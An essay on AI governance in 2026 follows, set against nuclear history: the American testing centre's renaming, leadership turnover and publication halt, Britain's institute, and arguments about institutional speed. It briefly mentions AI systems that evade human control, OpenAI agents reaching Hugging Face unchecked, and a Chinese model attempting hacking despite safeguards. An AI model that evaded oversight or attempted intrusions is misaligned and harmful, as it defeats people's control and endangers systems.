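The American change in June 2025 went further. When the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced it, he complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is now the industry's main point of contact in the government. Its staff arrange voluntary agreements and test for "demonstrable risks", such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. They are also supposed to guard against "burdensome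 and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and ensure American "dominance" of international standards. Those last two tasks promote American industry, so the same small staff may have to look for flaws in an American model and argue against European rules for it.

The second American renaming probably means less than the first, though it sounds more dramatic. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA rushing to make the same change, so nobody had singled out the testing centre. The centre's duties are nearly the same as those Lutnick announced in 2025. Its new name puts "innovation" ahead of "standards", which the order did not require, but whoever chose the name may only have wanted to keep a similar acronym.

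### The American centre in 2026

The changes to the American centre's leadership, publications and reporting line are more worrying than its renaming. In a November story carried by ABC News, the Associated Press found that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, also told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

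In April, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the director's job after four days. The next director, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, and the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, gave this account in a letter to Lutnick and wrote that many people blamed Burns' removal on the administration's hostility to Anthropic. It is less clear why Fall left, because Khanna describes him as having resigned but also cites reports that the White House forced him out.

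The halt in publication began in June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out Trump's order of 2 June. The order let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results of its classified hacking tests with developers and researchers.

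There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because a detailed account of what a model can break into might help an attacker. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, supported the administration's security aims in a letter to two White House officials on 26 June, but asked them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" because other researchers build on it.

The centre has published some work since the June instruction, so "stopped publishing" is too strong. NIST lists several later items, including assessments of two models from the Chinese company Z.ai. In July the centre and the British institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting hacking operations. In the autumn the centre released advice on preparing for incidents while training and testing models. On 24 November, sixteen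 days after the Associated Press story, it asked for public comments on the draft guidance in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability a model gives its user, for instance someone trying to make a weapon.

All three of those assessments concern Chinese models, so Americans can't read what the centre found in the American models that most of them use. Khanna complained in his letter that the centre had also stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which Trump's own AI plan had told it to study and publish as appropriate. A wish to protect American companies might explain why the findings on American models are unpublished, but American developers would gain nothing from the omission Khanna described.

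The reporting line had been changing for months. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier. The Information cited a White House official, who blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, while the Associated Press relied on former officials worried about reprisals against current staff. These sources had very different interests but gave similar accounts, so the basic change is probably real.

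Its effect is harder to predict. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Kratsios has told lawmakers that the centre would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Even with more money, the centre could still lose the freedom to publish unfavourable findings.

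### What continued in Britain

The British institute provides the best evidence against drift. In October 2026, twenty months after Kyle changed its name, the government announced that the institute's scientists were testing the latest models, following work with developers and the American government. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the institute was also working with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

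Ministers said they would consider strengthening a cyber security bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human control. They also wanted a way to report near misses. People worried about loss of control long before the renaming, and it can happen without any criminal or foreign spy. This work has not shrunk, which suggests that "security" covers more than protection from hostile people.

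The government also promised to support AI verification, or checking developers' claims about how they built and tested a system. Details were to follow in the coming months, so the promise is weaker evidence than the tests already under way. The announcement deserves some caution because it is the government's account of its own work, and much of it concerns economic growth and wider use of AI in public services. But the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control the risks, which a minister interested only in promoting the industry would be unlikely to say.

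### How far the AEC comparison goes

The AEC could refuse to license a reactor, and from 1954 it also had a legal duty to help the nuclear industry grow. If it put promotion ahead of safety, it could approve a plant that it should have stopped. The AI institutes started with neither the licensing power nor the duty to promote. An institute that began to favour promotion would have no rules to relax, but it could test less thoroughly or withhold its findings.

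This failure matters less where another body regulates. In the EU, the AI Office can demand information from a developer regardless of what an institute publishes. The failure is more serious in the United States, which has no federal law on frontier AI and where the centre's tests are part of the secret framework for early access. If the centre's findings influence whether the Commerce Department sends another letter like the one about Fable 5, the centre is already closer to the AEC's position than it was in 2023.

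People also use "drift" for largely unrelated changes. In promotional drift, a safety body's work or mission shifts towards promoting the industry it was meant to check. The American centre has drifted slightly in this way, because its staff now have to resist foreign regulation of the companies whose models they test. However, a cabinet secretary gave the centre this duty, whereas Congress gave the AEC its promotional duty.

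Political control means that elected officials and their appointees decide who leads a body and what it may publish. This control does not necessarily help the industry. The administration removed a former Anthropic researcher, which did not help Anthropic, and two months later it made the company withdraw its two best models. If the White House can silence testers to protect a company, it can also use them against a company it dislikes. The evidence from 2026 points mostly to political control and much less to promotion of the industry.

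The British change mainly narrowed the institute's remit. The staff stopped looking at some harms and may well have studied the rest more thoroughly. This was a loss for people who worry most about bias, but probably not for those who worry about catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

These problems need different remedies. In 1974, Congress separated promoting nuclear power from regulating it by giving promotion to another agency. Splitting the American AI centre in the same way would do little to reduce political control. A fixed term for the director and a legal duty to publish would be more useful for that. If a body's remit has become too narrow, a government can assign the missing subjects to another body.

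The AI institutes changed course much sooner than the AEC. The British institute's remit narrowed 15 months after it opened, and the American institute got its new duties 19 months after Kamala Harris announced the institute. The AEC had operated for nearly eight years before Congress told it to promote private nuclear power. Lutnick could act quickly because no statute defined the American centre's mission. The next commerce secretary could reverse the change just as quickly, whereas ending the AEC's dual mandate took an act of Congress.

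### The bill to make the American centre permanent

A House bill would give the centre a basis in law. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor is Jay Obernolte, the Republican who worked with Lori Trahan on wider AI legislation. The bill would rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which would be its fourth name, and authorise twice its current budget.

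Obernolte thought the funding was too low and proposed five times as much, but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say how much the centre needed. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that a procedural rule blocked attempts to authorise more money. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment that would have removed a limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

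The unanimous vote shows that both parties want the centre to survive. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This may mean the company values competent testing, though a developer could also want a well-funded centre with no binding authority instead of a regulator. Like the other unfinished AI bills, the bill will lapse in January unless both chambers pass it first, which looks unlikely.

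If a later Congress writes the centre into law, the duties it assigns will matter more than the budget or the name. A statute would stop a commerce secretary from abolishing the centre unilaterally, but the Atomic Energy Commission always had a statute, and that statute gave it the duty to promote nuclear energy. If Congress wrote the centre's present mission into law unchanged, staff who test American models would have a legal duty to oppose foreign regulation of those models, and only another act of Congress could remove that duty.

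## Does the nuclear comparison flatter or condemn AI governance?

Optimists and critics both use the nuclear record to judge AI governance, but both of their arguments depend on a step that the record doesn't support. Optimists say that AI got its institutions early, while critics say that governments had a clear warning and ignored it.

The optimistic argument has three premises and a conclusion:

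1. The world survived nuclear weapons even though institutions came slowly.
2. AI institutions are arriving faster.
3. Faster institutions lower risk.
4. So the risk from AI is manageable.

The speed of AI governance is relevant to safety only if faster institutions lower risk. The world's survival of the nuclear era does little to support that claim. Nuclear institutions were built slowly, so if they were enough to keep the world safe, the nuclear record is no evidence that speed matters. If something else kept the world safe, AI needs an equivalent, which opening more institutes won't provide.

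AI governance has created institutions faster than nuclear governance did, but it has mostly not established binding powers faster, unless one counts China's chatbot rules.

### What kept the peace

Nobody has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Leaders may have feared retaliation, or thought that using the bomb was wrong or pointless. Treaties and agencies may have held them back, or they may have been lucky. All four explanations fit the outcome, so we can't tell from the outcome alone which is right. Zaidi and Dafoe add that one large shock could have changed the course of nuclear history, and they advise studying how leaders made their decisions instead of relying on outcomes.

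The superpowers had no hotline, test ban or limit on their arsenals during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, so arms control can't explain why they survived it. The Soviets had no bomb to retaliate with until August 1949, so the United States must have had reasons other than nuclear deterrence for not attacking them before then.

Several American generals wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening war. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why the United States didn't attack. The public was tired of war, the army had shrunk, and Soviet troops could have overrun much of Europe. American planners also knew little about where the Soviet nuclear plants were or how close the Soviets were to a bomb, and better information might have made war more likely.

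Records of near-accidents are the best evidence of how much luck mattered, because they show what stopped each one. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had kept one of them from exploding. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Engineers had designed the switch to prevent accidents, but it was partly luck that Petrov was on duty, since another officer might have passed the warning on. A historian who sorted every known case this way could estimate how much safety came from preparation and how much from chance, although governments still keep many of the records secret.

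Institutions probably deserve more credit for limiting the spread of the bomb. There are nine nuclear-armed states, far fewer than Kennedy feared. How much credit institutions deserve depends on why particular governments gave up their weapons programs. If they stopped because they expected inspectors to catch them, the IAEA deserves the credit. But the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on it for protection, to stop weapons work in the 1970s, and South Africa dismantled its bombs before it joined the NPT in 1991.

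If nuclear restraint came mostly from deterrence, the nuclear record is less reassuring about AI. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra warheads add little once a country can absorb an attack and still retaliate. They see no obvious point at which more advanced AI stops giving a country an advantage, so rivals have less reason to settle for what they have.

### Whether faster institutions lower risk

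In the Chatham House interview *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a recent book on Google DeepMind, takes the common-sense view that the sooner governments regulate AI, the better.

The early nuclear record gives this view little support. Stalin created his Special Committee two weeks after Hiroshima, and the AEC started work within 17 months, but both existed largely to make bombs. The UN commission of 1946 was the fastest international effort, and it failed. The IAEA and the treaties, which did more to limit the danger, came much later. Bodies that required nothing from a rival state were quicker to set up, so this doesn't mean that delay helped.

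Moving quickly could even have increased the danger. Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet uranium as an early step, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that international inspections might have made an attack on the Soviet programme easier. American generals were already calling for such an attack, so Stalin had good reason to worry.

Secrecy also led to bad decisions. General Groves controlled much of the information about the bomb, and from late 1945 he usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build one. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science officials, had advised in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union took five years. Zaidi and Dafoe trace Truman's belief in a long American monopoly directly to Groves. Few people had the information to challenge his estimate, and American officials who expected a long lead saw less reason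 to fear an arms race. Secrecy about the American framework for testing AI models creates a similar risk, since few outsiders can check what officials conclude from the tests.

The campaign for a domestic law drew effort away from the international talks. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, found that in 1946 American scientists put far more energy into civilian control of the Atomic Energy Commission than into studying their government's international plan. That may be one reason the plan's weaknesses got less scrutiny.

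An expert body can be set up early and still lack independence. In *Strange Stability*, Matias (2026) discusses a history of Cold War arms control. Two physicists in that history, Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, had contracts with weapons makers that later scientist-activists did not know about. Matias advises people who work on AI policy to watch for terms that hide more than they explain, and suggests that these may include "safety" and "alignment".

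The best argument for building institutions early comes from Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper. They conclude from case studies in finance, cybersecurity and public health that governments respond best to a crisis when they can use institutions, experts and monitoring that already exist. The IAEA's later role under the NPT fits this pattern. So a weak AI institute may lower risk years after it opens, if it still has good staff and a safety mission when governments need it.

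### Why support for international control rose and fell

The American plan of 1946 would have put every dangerous nuclear plant in the world under an international authority. Zaidi and Dafoe think it remarkable that the idea got as far as it did, and give four reasons:

- The public and officials expected the next major war to be nuclear and to destroy whole cities.
- A terrible war had just ended, and many people thought that ordinary politics had failed.
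- Governments were already founding new international bodies, including the United Nations.
- The scientists who had built the bomb organised themselves and campaigned for the plan.

Support for international control was broad but shallow. In February 1946 the public learned of Soviet atomic spies, and many Americans turned against sharing control. Soviet behaviour towards Turkey and Iran persuaded American officials that concessions would not work. Some of the plan's most powerful supporters had only ever wanted it on terms that required little of the United States. Baruch gave up once the talks stalled, and Truman had lost interest by the middle of 1946. A year later even Oppenheimer asked the American delegate to withdraw from the negotiations.

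Few of these conditions hold for AI in 2026. The public is worried, and a poll cited by Ferguson (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* found that 76% of Americans think AI needs regulation. But no recent catastrophe has discredited ordinary politics, and the American government opposes even the UN's scientific panel. Many of the best-informed experts work for companies that sell AI. Support could still grow quickly, as it did in 1945, but the nuclear case suggests it might last only a few months, so diplomats would need a detailed proposal ready.

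### The case against AI governance

The critics' argument also has three premises:

1. The people building frontier AI warned about it early and in public.
2. Governments had the nuclear arms race to learn from.
3. Four years after ChatGPT's release, there are still no binding international limits on frontier AI.
4. So governments have done worse than their predecessors, and with less excuse.

The warnings came early. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That year Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, called for an international "technoprudential" regime, like those for financial stability and climate change. Ferguson says that few people took any notice. In September 2026, *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) still described a struggle to turn the industry's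 warnings into action.

But the bomb's makers also warned early. The physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 to consider international control, and Roosevelt afterwards wondered whether Bohr was a security risk. Manhattan Project scientists founded the Federation of American Scientists in November 1945, three months after Hiroshima, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). AI's makers spoke publicly before any comparable disaster, so legislators can't say they weren't warned. The makers' companies also kept building and selling the technology, which gave legislators a reason to doubt how worried the makers were.

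Some critics overstate how little governments have done. VandeHei (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, writes that American leaders let AI grow with "no serious effort to control it". That claim ignores California's law and the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June. Ferguson, writing ten days before that action, called the lack of American regulation a conscious decision, citing a March 2026 document in which the White House told Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI. His description still fits federal legislation, but no longer fits everything the government does.

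Critics who fault AI governance for lacking a treaty have to address the fact that nuclear arms had no limits at the same age either. In August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, the UN talks had failed and neither superpower had accepted any limit. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts that by early 1963 the two governments disagreed about a complete test ban only over the number of on-site inspections each year. The United States wanted seven, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. They never agreed, and settled that summer for a partial ban without inspectors.

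This reply refutes the claim that today's governments have done worse than their predecessors on international limits. It doesn't show that they have done well, because the nuclear record as of 1949, before most of the arms race, is a low standard.

It is harder to judge whether governments now have less excuse. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that today's great powers know more about each other than the superpowers did in 1946, and that their interests are less directly opposed. Wilkinson and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that the United States has no incentive to restrain its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and that China can't let outsiders examine its models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The Soviet Union had a similar objection to inspectors.

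Governments have less excuse for neglecting work that needs no treaty. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) draws on nuclear verification to argue that experts should start the technical work of verifying limits on AI now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. The post also proposes an exchange between verification experts. Britain did not promise to support such work until October 2026.

### How writers in 2026 use the comparison

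Gibbons thinks the nuclear analogy is misleading AI policy, though she finds part of it useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can likewise decide alone to release a model. The comparison is a good reminder of how dangerous it is to give one person so much responsibility. But a launch kills people directly, whereas a released model does harm later, when other people misuse it. Nuclear history has no equivalent of offering a powerful general capability to the public. She also objects to the popular idea of AI development as a new Manhattan Project, and wants the American government to have more time to deal with the threats.

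Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that governments will agree on binding global rules until a crisis makes inaction too damaging. They think a crisis, though unwelcome, could weaken vetoes and speed up decisions in a way that better-designed summits can't. Their examples include the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident, which led to new international rules on nuclear safety, and the 2008 financial crisis, which led to stricter rules for banks. They want governments to draft treaties in advance and to give AI safety institutes formal duties in an emergency.

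The nuclear record only partly supports this argument. The superpowers agreed on the hotline and the partial test ban within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis. But Hiroshima was a far greater shock, and the talks that followed failed. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that crises often produce bad governance. The Hugging Face break-in, four months after their paper, was probably too small to test their argument. It contributed to new company promises and several lawsuits, but no government accepted an international limit because of it.

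One of the paper's own authors sees an alternative to waiting for a crisis. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails against losing control of AI, provided that the United States and China take part.

Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, wants the United States and China to negotiate now. He compares 2026 to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the bomb. China is behind in AI and may fear an American cyberattack, so it might try to take control of Taiwan, which makes nearly all the most advanced chips. To avoid this, he proposes détente, a deliberate easing of tension, based on AI arms control. The two countries would use their joint lead to stop the spread of models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, and companies would agree to stop releasing ever more advanced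 models to the public.

Ferguson's comparison raises a problem for this plan. He says the Soviets refused to discuss arms limits until they had caught up, but China should want to negotiate because it is behind. Stalin was also behind and open to attack in 1946, and he responded by building a bomb as fast as he could. Ferguson answers that today's American leaders show much less restraint than Truman did, which gives China more to fear. That fear could make Chinese leaders more willing to negotiate, or it could make them rush to catch up. There may also be little time left to contain models like Mythos. Anthropic estimated that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months, and more than six months have passed since the company announced the model in April.

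### Faster, fast enough, effective

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three separate verdicts as one.

| Verdict | What it compares | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Faster than nuclear | AI institutions with nuclear ones | Dates for the same kind of institution, from matching starts |
| Fast enough | Institutions with the danger | Whether officials can act before serious harm occurs |
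| Effective | What happened with what would have happened otherwise | Decisions that people changed because of an institution |

An institution can meet one of these standards and fail another. The UN commission was set up quickly but achieved almost nothing. The partial test ban took 18 years, but it ended American, Soviet and British nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The IAEA was founded too late to affect the superpowers' first arsenals, but early enough to affect most of the countries that might have built bombs later.

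Optimists are wrong to infer from "faster than nuclear" that AI governance is fast enough, because a safety institute that opened sooner than the AEC did may still be too late for its own technology. Voluntary bodies can get results without the power to punish, although critics sometimes assume otherwise. OpenAI, for example, quickly repaired the flaws that American testers found in ChatGPT Agent.

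Whether AI governance is fast enough depends on the danger. A new law comes too late for a model that anyone can already download, but it could still be in time for one that a company hasn't trained yet. In the one serious test so far, nobody outside OpenAI stopped its agents before they reached Hugging Face.

Effectiveness is the hardest of the three to judge because it requires guessing what would have happened without the institution. The Commerce Department plainly changed what Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026, but it is much less clear that this made anyone safer, since Anthropic called the reported flaws minor.
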